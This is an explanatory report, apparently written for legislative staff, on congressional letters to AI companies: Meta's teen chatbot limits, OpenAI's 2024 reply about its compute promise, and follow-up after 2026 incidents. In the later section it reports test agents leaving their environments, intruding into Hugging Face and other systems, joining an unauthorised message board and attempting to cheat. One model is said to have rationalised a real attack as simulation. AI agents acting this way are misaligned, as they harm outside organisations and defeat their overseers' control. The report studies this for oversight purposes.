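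There is much less independent evidence that the chatbots now behave better. Common Sense Media tested Meta AI before the limits took effect, so its results show why the limits were needed but not whether they worked. In 2026 Meta publicised an assessment by Alice, a safety-testing firm, which found that teenagers' accounts on Instagram encountered 68 percent less mature content than those on a competitor's platform. But Meta had requested the test, which covered posts, searches and account settings, not conversations with AI, according to Help Net Security's *Meta adds stricter guardrails for teen feeds* (2026). Also at Meta's request, more than 75 clinicians reviewed Meta AI's answers to hundreds of prompts about suicide and self-harm.

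In the Instagram test, Alice found some accounts that Meta's systems had failed to detect, Meta changed the systems, and Alice tested them again. A senator could ask Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI to let an outside body test their chatbots in the same way, using accounts registered to teenagers and accounts of teenagers who claim to be adults, and to publish the failure rates. Common Sense Media could also repeat its 2025 tests without anyone's permission.

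### The GUARD Act

The letters match the GUARD Act better than they match most of the product changes. The ten senators had asked for clearer notice that AI characters are not human, and the bill would require chatbots to disclose this. Padilla and his colleagues had complained in June 2025 about chatbots posing as therapists, and the bill would bar chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. At least four of the ten who wrote to Meta in August became sponsors: Hawley, Britt, Welch and Ruben Gallego. FastDemocracy's *GUARD Act* lists the last two. This does not show that the letters led to the bill. Bereaved parents had told Hawley's subcommittee their stories in September, and the senators may have put the same concerns into both the letters and the bill.

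The Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026, after narrowing it. According to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026), the senators limited mandatory age checks to companion chatbots and dropped a reminder every 30 minutes that the chatbot is not human, but kept the notice at the start of each conversation. They also softened a provision that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, but raised the maximum fine to $250,000 per offence.

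Alex Padilla voted for the bill but worried about the security of the data that companies would collect to check ages. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill* reports that a software trade group opposed it over privacy and free speech, and that civil liberties groups called its language too broad. The privacy concern is reasonable, because a company cannot reliably exclude children without checking adults too. Brian Schatz, whose office published the August letter, joined Ted Cruz and two others in introducing the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental controls and consent rather than a ban on companions for all minors.

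The committee formally reported the GUARD Act to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, according to the list of actions in wtfvote.us' *GUARD Act*, and there is no sign that the Senate has voted on it since. There is also a House version. Hawley and Richard Durbin did get another child-safety bill into a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress usually passes. The child-safety bill would make it easier for victims of sexual exploitation to sue online platforms. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) does not mention the GUARD Act among the measures that might pass this way.

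If Congress does not pass the GUARD Act before this session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Blumenthal will then be in a Democratic majority, which Lau and colleagues report as 56 to 44, and Hawley will be in the minority. New York has gone further than California. Its governor signed a law on 28 October 2026 that will forbid chatbots to simulate companionship with minors, claim to be human or flatter them, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

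## Reading a company's reply, with OpenAI's 2024 answer as the example

A company can reply to a letter promptly and politely without answering its questions. A legislator's staff can check for this by comparing the reply with the questions and marking each answer. OpenAI's reply to five senators in July 2024 is a good example because it mixes useful answers with evasions and information that was already public. Staff can also check some of the company's promises against later events.

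### The letter of 22 July 2024

Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Sam Altman after two months of bad news about OpenAI. In May, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its research on controlling future AI systems, resigned, and Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Vox also revealed that former employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. In June, current and former employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. In July, newspapers reported a hack of OpenAI, rushed safety tests, and a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets. The whistleblowers who filed it alleged that OpenAI's employment agreements illegally discouraged staff from going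 to regulators.

The senators cited reports on all of this in their letter, which is on Schatz's website (U.S. Senate, 2024). They asked 12 numbered questions, several with multiple parts, and requested answers by 13 August.

The senators never asked the obvious question of how long OpenAI's safety testing of its model GPT-4o took, although they cited a Washington Post report on the testing. According to a later Post article carried by the Press Herald, an OpenAI representative had said that the company "squeezed" the testing into a week, though a spokesperson denied that it had cut corners.

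OpenAI posted several statements on X before it replied to the senators' letter. The Decoder's *U.S. senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* notes that these posts, possibly prompted by the letter, were about the company's new safety committee and the changes it was making to employment contracts.

### Marking the answers

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, nine days after the senators wrote and almost two weeks before their deadline. Passages that others quoted from his letter, together with press accounts, show how he dealt with eight of the 12 questions. A fair marking would be:

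| Question | OpenAI's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Will OpenAI keep its promise of 20 percent of computing power for safety research, and how? | It continues to uphold the promise, which it described in new words | Partial |
| 2. Can it confirm that it will not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements? | Yes, except where the agreement is mutual | Restatement of existing policy |
| 3. Will it remove other terms that could penalise staff who speak out, such as exclusion from share sales? | It has never cancelled anyone's vested equity and will not | Answer to a different question |
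| 4. How can staff raise concerns, and have any raised concerns about cybersecurity? | It has had an anonymous hotline since March 2024 | Partial |
| 6. Does it follow the rules against retaliation that it imposes on its suppliers? | Its handbook forbids retaliation and lets staff report to any government agency | Restatement of existing policy |
| 7. Does it let independent experts test its systems before release? | It consulted more than 100 outside experts on the risks of GPT-4o | Full |
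| 8. Will it involve independent experts in testing and governance? | It has set up a safety and security committee, which is reviewing its processes | Restatement of existing policy |
| 9. Will it commit to giving US agencies its next model for testing before release? | It is moving towards an agreement on early access | Partial |

The other four questions were about protection against theft, monitoring after release, public assessments of older models' effects, and the company's 2023 commitments to the White House. Those quotations and accounts don't cover Kwon's answers to these questions, so it would be unfair to grade the answers.

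Restating an existing policy is evasive when a legislator has asked for something new, but it can be a reasonable answer to other questions. When the senators asked about retaliation, they cleverly held OpenAI to a standard the company had written for others, and OpenAI could reasonably answer by describing its existing handbook.

OpenAI's answer on outside testing earned the only full mark, in large part because the question was easy. Kwon could answer it fully without saying how many days the experts had, which version of GPT-4o they saw, or whether OpenAI acted on their findings.

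The answer about the hotline shows the opposite problem. The senators had asked a factual question about whether employees had raised cybersecurity concerns. Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher who follows AI companies' safety promises, published a critique of the reply within days and listed this among the most important questions OpenAI had ignored.

### The promise of 20 percent

OpenAI made its promise about computing power on 5 July 2023, when it announced a research team called Superalignment under Sutskever and Leike. The team's task was to find ways of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The wording of the promise then shifted, and the senators were responsible for one of the changes:

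| Source | How much | For what | Over what period |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement, July 2023 | 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date" | Making superintelligence follow human intent | Four years |
| The senators' question, 22 July 2024 | 20 percent of "its computing resources" | Research on AI safety | Not stated |
| Kwon's reply, 31 July 2024 | At least 20 percent of what it "had secured" | AI safety efforts across the company | "Multi-year" |
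| Altman's post on X, 1 August 2024 | At least 20 percent of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the entire company | Not stated |

The difference in the first column of wording is large because AI companies add computing power quickly. Suppose OpenAI had 1,000 units in July 2023 and 10,000 three years later. The original promise would oblige it to devote 200 units to the research, only 2 percent of the later total. Anyone who read Altman's post, which NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* reproduces, could reasonably have expected 2,000. Kwon's version was more accurate on this point, but a reader would have to notice the words "had secured" and know why they mattered.

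Kwon also wrote that OpenAI had always intended the commitment to apply to safety work across the company, "not just to a specific team". This was partly right, since *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) called the new team OpenAI's main bet but said the company expected many other teams to contribute. However, those teams were meant to help control superintelligence, and OpenAI described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. Under Kwon's broader description, the company could count that existing work towards the 20 percent. The senators had made this easier by asking about "AI safety" in general instead of quoting the announcement.

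There was already strong evidence that the Superalignment team had not received the computing power its members expected. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team. They told him managers had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, although its total use never came close to 20 percent. One said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until a large share in the last year. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. The senators cited Kahn's article in a footnote, so they knew about the ambiguity but did not ask OpenAI to resolve it.

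In April 2026 The New Yorker published a more exact estimate. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between one and two percent of the company's computing power, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. A researcher added that most of this was on the oldest chips. When Leike complained, the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money. When the magazine asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew.

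These reports make it much harder to believe that OpenAI was on course to keep its promise as first worded. They do not prove that Kwon's statement was false, because they give one team's share of the company's total, while he was describing a share of the 2023 stock spread over every team. The four years end in July 2027, so the company can still say it has time.

A follow-up letter could close most of these gaps with one question: "How much computing power had OpenAI secured on 5 July 2023, and how much of that amount has it used for superintelligence alignment in each year since?" If OpenAI calls the first number a trade secret, it could still give the yearly amounts as percentages of it.

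### Non-disparagement agreements and share sales

A non-disparagement agreement bars current or former staff from criticising the company. OpenAI's was unusually harsh. Kahn reports that departing staff had to sign it or forfeit their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The company could also take back the shares of anyone who signed and later criticised it or acknowledged that the clause existed.

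OpenAI abandoned these terms before the five senators wrote. After Vox exposed them in May 2024, Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed", had not known about the provision, and that the company had never used it. Later that month, OpenAI voided the terms for current and former employees and notified them. Kwon told the senators this and added that the company had sent a further notice and updated its documents in July. It is unclear whether it did so before or after receiving their letter on the 22nd.

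The senators therefore gained little beyond a written assurance, which is still worth having because they can quote it if OpenAI breaks it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* reports that the assurance did not cover mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Such agreements can be fair to both sides, but OpenAI could have told the senators how many people were still bound by one and whether any of them had worked on safety.

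The senators' question about share sales was better because it anticipated an evasion. OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, so employees who want to sell depend largely on "tender offers", in which the company lets investors buy shares from staff. A former employee excluded from these offers would still own the shares but might be unable to sell them for years. The senators described this risk and asked OpenAI to commit to removing any term that allowed it.

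Kwon answered that OpenAI had never cancelled vested equity and would not do so, whatever agreements people had signed. That could be entirely true even if the company barred its critics from every sale of shares. Stein-Perlman thought the answer was audacious, since the senators had clearly anticipated this evasion. It also puzzled him. He doubted that OpenAI would really exclude anyone after promising to respect their equity, and he knew that it had said something internally about including former staff. If he was right, OpenAI could have given a clear yes and conceded almost nothing. The senators could have followed up by asking whether former employees would be able to sell in the next tender offer on the same terms as current employees, regardless of what they had said in public.

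### Early access for government testers

The senators asked OpenAI to commit to letting US agencies test its next foundation model (a large general-purpose model used to build products) before release. Kwon replied that the company was "moving towards an agreement" to give the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up in 2023, early access to the next model. Altman repeated this on X the next day. The answer was only partial, because neither committed OpenAI to anything if the talks failed.

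But OpenAI did soon reach an agreement. On 29 August 2024 the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced memoranda with both OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models from each company before and after release, which went further than the single model Kwon had mentioned. The senators deserve little of the credit, since the talks were already under way when Kwon replied, and Anthropic also signed without having received their letter.

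The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). NIST said the institute planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements but did not mention any power to delay a release.

The arrangement has continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In May 2026 the centre renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson confirmed in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the two older partnerships were continuing. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers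 often supplied versions with weaker safeguards so that it could test them thoroughly. The announcement does not specify which models the centre tested or for how long.

The government has had more influence over releases than the 2024 memorandum suggested. The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models and, at the government's request, initially limited them to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI said it did not want this to become the normal way to release models. It may not have felt free to refuse the request, because earlier that month the Commerce Department had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models.

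The testing is still voluntary, and the centre had no permanent legal standing when the new agreements were signed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The White House completed its own testing framework in August but had still not published it by 10 September 2026, CBS News reports in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's promise also did not cover other governments. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, describes reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would deny the UK's AI Security Institute access to new models.

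Kwon's promise of early access has held up better than his statement on computing power. One reason is that the promise concerned a definite event involving a government body that announced the result itself, so the senators did not have to rely on OpenAI's account.

### Grassley's letter, and Warren and Trahan's

Chuck Grassley, then the senior Republican on the Senate Budget Committee, wrote to Altman the day after Kwon replied. His staff had already spoken to OpenAI's on 19 and 29 July and requested records. Grassley (2024) made three requests, due on 15 August:

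- copies of any employment, severance and confidentiality agreements that OpenAI had revised
- the number of times since 2023 that employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, with the records of each request and whether OpenAI had allowed it
- the number of SEC investigations the company had faced since 2023, with the basis and outcome of each

The five senators had mostly asked OpenAI to confirm or describe its policies. Grassley asked for the contracts themselves, which would show whether the company had removed the restrictions. He also asked for a list of staff requests for consent to give confidential information to federal authorities, which would help show whether staff needed that consent, as the whistleblowers had alleged.

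OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, responded through the press that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to report to any government agency. She also said that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. Grassley's spokesperson said that OpenAI had still not provided the documents his staff had requested in July. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever provided them. Grassley later introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

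On 8 August Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, sent a longer letter with a deadline of 22 August. Warren and Trahan (2024) cited Kwon's reply by page and asked about the hotline and handbook he had described. They asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had come of them, and whether OpenAI had punished anyone for using it. They requested every version of the handbook since January 2022 and asked which document would prevail if it conflicted with an employee's contract. They also requested copies of the notices that OpenAI had sent to staff in May and July.

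Warren and Trahan also asked about rushed testing, which the five senators had not. Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's safety board approved it, and Warren and Trahan requested a list of every time a product had bypassed safety procedures. Kwon had written that a Deployment Safety Board approved the release of models above a capability threshold, so they asked what the threshold was, and whether the agreement with the AI Safety Institute would let it delay or stop a release. They also asked about Altman's investments in companies that did business with OpenAI, including whether OpenAI's board had ever made him sell a holding or stay out of a decision.

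It is unclear what, if anything, Warren and Trahan obtained. NIST's announcement a week after their deadline answered part of their question about the institute, but it did not come from OpenAI. Even so, they had used a weak reply well by asking for a number or a document in response to each general statement in it.

### How evasive was the reply?

Stein-Perlman accused OpenAI of ignoring all the important questions and boasting about loosely related safety work. He criticized the passage on computing power most harshly, calling it "gaslighting", because he had understood the 20 percent to be for the Superalignment team. He later reread the announcement and accepted that the promise was for superintelligence research by any team. But he maintained that OpenAI had broken the spirit of the promise by denying the team computing power, and that it had exploited confusion over whether the percentage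 applied to the computing power it had in 2023 or to its current supply.

The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said the senators' requests were "not sufficient" to undo the agreements' chilling effect on staff, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. His clients wanted the SEC to take enforcement action, and a reply to the senators could not substitute for that.

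OpenAI deserves some credit for replying early to a letter it could have ignored, and for having already dropped its worst employment terms. It also could not announce an agreement with a government institute before the institute had signed. The senators made some of its vague answers possible by misquoting the 20 percent promise and asking several questions that a company could answer with just "yes".

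This defence does not apply to the answer on share sales, because the senators' question was precise and OpenAI could have answered it in a sentence. It applies only partly to the answer on computing power, because OpenAI knew what it had promised in 2023 and could have corrected the senators' wording. Stein-Perlman was too harsh about the reply as a whole, but he was right about the questions that would have been most inconvenient for the company to answer directly.

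### A checklist for reading a reply

1. Number every question and sub-question, and mark each answer as full, partial, a restatement of existing policy, an answer to a different question, or none. If the company replies in general prose, as Makanju did on elections, match each passage to a question first.
2. Compare any promise with its original wording. Check the amount, the purpose, the starting point and the end date.
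3. Ask whether the company could do exactly what the legislator was worried about and still have told the truth.
4. Date each action, and separate what the company did before the letter from what it has done since and what it only plans.
5. Look for exceptions, and ask how many people or models they cover.
6. When the company says that it is working towards something, write down what would show that it had finished, who else could confirm it, and when to look.
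7. List the missing numbers and documents and send the list back with a new deadline, as Casar did after OpenAI's reply about its AI agents in 2026.

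## Following up on a poor answer, as after the AI agent incidents of 2026

A legislator who gets a poor answer can press the company again or take the matter to someone with more power. Members of Congress tried both in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. By October, each company had sent a partial reply and the Senate had held one hearing, but neither company appears to have released the records that the first letters requested.

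### What the companies disclosed in July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and developer tools, announced that an intruder it suspected was an AI agent had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own and had left its test environment. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests, the earliest in April, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026). Both companies had been testing their models' hacking abilities without the usual safeguards. OpenAI took several days to notice the intrusion, and Anthropic took about three months.

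The basic facts were therefore public before Casar wrote to either company. He could still usefully ask about what was not public, such as whether there had been other incidents and whether anyone had missed a warning.

### Casar's three letters

Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, sent three letters on 10 August. He and Doris Matsui led the letter to OpenAI, which contained 23 numbered questions with a total of 33 lettered parts. Anthropic received 17 questions. The members gave both companies until 24 August to answer and asked them to publish their logs of the incidents.

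Accounts differ on how many members signed the letters. The published letter to OpenAI has 29 signatures, as Reuters reported. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026) gives the same total, counting 28 members besides Casar. The letter to Anthropic has 22 signatures, all from members who also signed the letter to OpenAI. Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents* (2026) matches this, counting 21 members besides Casar, but MeriTalk reported 23, which seems to be a mistake.

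Some of the questions were very good. The members asked what level OpenAI had assigned the models under its own Preparedness Framework, when and by whose decision, and whether the required safeguards were in place before the test began (Representative Casar's office). OpenAI could have answered these questions in a few lines. The members also asked what the company still did not know.

The best question to Anthropic used the company's own research to challenge its explanation of the incidents. Anthropic had blamed operational failures rather than the models' goals, because the models had believed that their internet access was simulated. The evidence for this seemed to be what the models had written while reasoning, but Anthropic had itself found that models' written reasoning often omits the factors that drive their behaviour. The members therefore asked whether Anthropic had tested the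 explanation in any other way, such as by rerunning the same situations with something changed.

Other questions were easier to ignore. The members asked each company to commit to measures that would "guarantee" that nothing similar happened again, which no honest developer could promise. OpenAI also had just two weeks to respond to more than 50 questions and sub-questions, so it could answer many of them and still skip the most awkward.

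The third letter went to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House. Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 members in all, asked him to work with committees to schedule open hearings where the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. Johnson had little reason to agree. According to *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026), he had met Sam Altman in June, called the meeting very good and productive, and spoken of a light-touch framework for AI. His spokesman did not respond to MeriTalk. The members had also devoted a paragraph to AI's threat to jobs, which made the letter easier to treat as a general complaint about the industry.

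### What came back

Anthropic replied on 24 August, the day of the deadline. According to Casar, OpenAI replied a week late, on 31 August. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates OpenAI's letter to 2 September, the day Casar's office published both replies.

Casar wrote to both companies that they had failed to release the logs, but Mother Jones reported that OpenAI had eventually provided some of them. Casar's account is probably more reliable, because he was writing to the company about a reply he had just received, although he may have meant only that the companies had not made the logs public.

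Most of OpenAI's reply pointed to material that was already public, including the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, its report of 26 August, and an assessment that METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, published the same day with a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. OpenAI also wrote that it was building systems to shut down misbehaving agents automatically, work its report had already described. For now, automated alerts go to staff, who pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

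Sorting the disclosures by where they came from gives a fairer idea of what the letters achieved:

| Information | Where it came from | Did Casar's letters draw it out? |
|---|---|---|
| About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | METR's assessment | Probably not |
| OpenAI's security systems raised alarms on 27 June and 5 July, but testing continued | Reports published by late August | Probably not |
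| OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown | OpenAI's report, then its reply | No |
| Anthropic ran follow-up experiments on what its models had believed | Anthropic's reply | Quite possibly, because the members had asked about this |
| The results of those experiments in any detail | Not disclosed | No |
| How often each company's models had overstepped their limits in the past year | Not disclosed | No, though the members asked both companies |

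OpenAI had given its Black Hat talk on 6 August, four days before Casar wrote, so it was already explaining itself in public. The letters may have encouraged it to put more into the report of 26 August, but OpenAI also had to satisfy its customers, regulators and the press.

Anthropic's reply seems to have contained more new information. Casar understood from it that one of the company's models had recognised that its action would be a real attack if the setting were real, and had then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. He also noted that Anthropic had begun reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. That timing fits the suspicion behind one of the members' questions, that Anthropic had found its own incidents only because a rival had disclosed its own first.

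METR's assessment was more informative than either letter. Two of its researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, and METR took no payment. But they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Casar, and they concentrated on the last week, as MeriTalk (2026) reports, although agents had been communicating without permission since May. METR also did not establish when OpenAI had learned of the problem. A legislator gains much more by asking about matters that were off limits to an independent investigator than by asking again about those the investigator covered well.

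### The second round

Casar (2026) did much of this in his follow-up to OpenAI on 2 September. He listed nine matters that the company had left unanswered, including the models' classification, how many times models had reached the internet without permission, and whether OpenAI had told any government agency. He quoted a footnote in which OpenAI mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not describe or count them. He also pointed out that METR had listed as an open question whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern.

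Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic that it had failed to answer a majority of the questions fully. He then used OpenAI's conduct as a standard, since OpenAI had quarantined the internal model at the centre of its incident, held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards, and published a full technical report. He asked whether Anthropic would hold back comparable work until METR had finished reviewing its incidents, and whether it would publish a report of the same depth, and by what date. Anthropic could hardly call this impossible when its main competitor had just done it. Casar could make the comparison because he had written to both companies at the same time.

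The follow-ups had weaknesses too. Casar signed them alone, while the original letters had 29 and 22 signatures. He demanded full answers to everything in those letters and repeated the request for a guarantee. OpenAI might have found it harder to ignore three questions that needed only a number or a date: how many times models had reached the internet without permission, when it had classified the models, and when it had first told a government agency.

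Casar also offered no compromise on the logs. A company has some legitimate reasons not to publish them, since hackers may learn from them what works or find victims' credentials. He was right that outsiders could not check Anthropic's assurances without the logs, and that six supervised days for chosen investigators are not the same as public release. But he could have asked OpenAI to give the complete logs to a federal cybersecurity agency, much as Chris Van Hollen did a week later, or to let METR return to examine the missing months.

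Both companies had until 15 September to answer, and neither appears to have published a further reply by then. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. This partly answered Casar's question about other incidents, but the disclosure came from OpenAI's own review of its models' activity, and there is no evidence that he prompted it.

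### Hawley's investigation

Josh Hawley had more power to follow up on a poor answer because he chaired a Senate subcommittee. On 9 September he wrote to Altman, opened an investigation and set a deadline of 1 October. He asked OpenAI 16 questions and requested a wide range of documents, according to Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. He asked why the company had let the tests continue after signs of trouble, which he called "reckless", and why the outside investigators had received only limited access. He wrote that they had been unable to query the internal model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity.

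The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* points out that the evidence for the charge of recklessness came from OpenAI's own report. Other companies may conclude that they should publish less. A legislator who wants candid reports in future should credit OpenAI for this one, ask about its gaps, and press companies that publish nothing at least as hard.

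Hawley requested a very broad set of documents, including source code, training materials, internal communications, logs, and the agreements that governed the outside investigators' work. OpenAI could reasonably say that it could not gather all of that in three weeks. The agreements would have been good documents to provide first, because they are presumably short, already exist, and would show who had set the limits on the inquiry.

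Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI seven questions of his own on the same day, with answers due on 24 September. He asked whether the company had denied METR and Redwood anything they requested, and when the board's safety committee had learned of the incidents (Senator Blumenthal's office). The two senators wrote separately this time, so OpenAI received two overlapping lists of questions with two deadlines.

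On 30 September Hawley's subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that, according to Hawley, Altman had been invited but declined to appear. Altman faced no penalty because it was only an invitation.

The senators heard instead from METR's president, Chris Painter, and several other experts. Painter said that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test, that roughly 1,200 had joined an unauthorised message board, and that the attack on Hugging Face was an offshoot of a more ambitious effort to cheat. Most of this was already in METR's assessment, but the hearing put it on the congressional record and let senators question the person responsible for the assessment. Painter could replace Altman as a witness to what the agents had done, but not to what OpenAI's managers had known and when,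 because METR had not investigated that.

Senators at the hearing also disagreed on questions that no reply from OpenAI could have settled. Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause, as manufacturers of faulty products do. Joni Ernst, another Republican, warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that the hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

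There is no public sign that OpenAI answered Hawley's questions by 1 October, beyond the statement it had already given to the press. Hawley had stronger options, such as a subpoena. The chair of the full Homeland Security committee can issue one without a vote, so Hawley needed to persuade only one colleague. It is not known whether he tried.

### What a company does with an order

On the day of Hawley's hearing, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced that he had subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face incident and other cybersecurity risks. OpenAI's response was warmer this time, with a spokesperson saying the next day that the company looked forward to providing information to Bonta's office, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

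A polite statement does not prove that OpenAI handed everything over, and the company may have disputed parts of the subpoena in private. But it could ignore Casar, whereas it had to respond to Bonta, who can ask a court to enforce his demand and can sue under state law. The Federal Trade Commission has a similar power, which it used in its 2025 inquiry into chatbots and children.

If legislators leave the questions to a regulator or prosecutor, some may never be asked, and the public may not see the answers. An attorney general wants to know whether a company broke the law, and may have no interest in how it classified a model under a voluntary framework. Investigators also tend to keep what they receive confidential, at least until they bring a case or settle. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but the office that receives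 the reports publishes nothing, and lawyers have not settled whether the duty covers a model that a company has used only internally, as The Next Web notes. A company's published reply to a legislator's letter may contain less information, but everyone can read it.

Private plaintiffs can also force a company to produce documents if their case reaches discovery. The day before the hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law and asked for an injunction. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit.

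### The steps of escalation

A legislator who is unhappy with a reply has roughly seven further steps available:

| Step | Authority needed | Main cost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send back the unanswered questions with a new date | None | A day or two of staff time | Casar to OpenAI and Anthropic, September 2026 |
| Ask for a briefing | None, though committee leaders are harder to refuse | Staff who understand the subject, and no public text | Ogles and Ramirez to OpenAI, July 2026 |
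| Ask a regulator or prosecutor to act | None | Control over the questions and the timing | Casar and colleagues on Google, November 2026 |
| Invite the chief executive to a hearing | Chair of a committee or subcommittee | Weeks of preparation, and perhaps an empty chair | Hawley and Altman, September 2026 |
| Demand an interview and threaten a subpoena | A chair who can issue one | Credibility, if the chair does not follow through | Three House chairs and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, November 2026 |
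| Issue the subpoena | Usually the chair alone in the House; in the Senate often the ranking member's consent or a vote | Months of argument over scope and privilege | Jim Jordan to Altman, November 2025 |
| Enforce it | A vote of the full chamber, then a prosecutor or court | Floor time, and a fight that the legislator may lose | None yet against an AI developer over safety |

Most of these steps take little effort compared with the last two, so it usually makes sense to start near the top of the list, except when evidence might disappear. Casar asked OpenAI and Anthropic to publish their logs but did not ask them to preserve them. A member of the minority cannot enforce a preservation request, but it takes only one sentence, and a company that deleted its records after receiving it would look very bad if a committee later asked for them. Hawley had included a preservation request in his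 2025 letter to Meta.

On 31 July, Andy Ogles and Delia Ramirez requested a briefing, which was a sensible early step. A legislator who requests one should agree with the company beforehand on what they may repeat. Otherwise, the company can stop them from discussing a subject by covering it in the briefing.

Invitations to hearings are common and do not always signal hostility. Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to testify about a Chinese espionage campaign that had used one of the company's products. Anthropic itself had disclosed the campaign. An executive in that position has useful information to offer, whereas Altman would have spent the hearing defending his own company's decisions.

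House chairs have used stronger methods when they cared enough about the subject. The same month, House Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan subpoenaed Altman for information on OpenAI's dealings with foreign governments over rules that he thought might limit Americans' speech (Bloomberg Government, *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules*, 2025). A House chair could have done the same over the Hugging Face incident.

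The fifth step can work very quickly. On 4 November 2026 the Republican chairs of three House committees asked Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip designer Nvidia, for a briefing because they were worried about advanced chips reaching China despite American export rules. On 12 November they asked him to sit for a recorded interview and gave him until 8 p.m. the next day to agree in writing "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). One of the chairs, Brian Mast, told reporters the same day that Huang had agreed to testify. Huang was also under other pressure, as he had resigned as chief executive the day before and the affair was already a national scandal. Still, the chairs moved from a polite request to a credible threat in eight days, while Casar waited 23 days to send his follow-up and had nothing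 to threaten OpenAI with.

### An old letter as proof of warning

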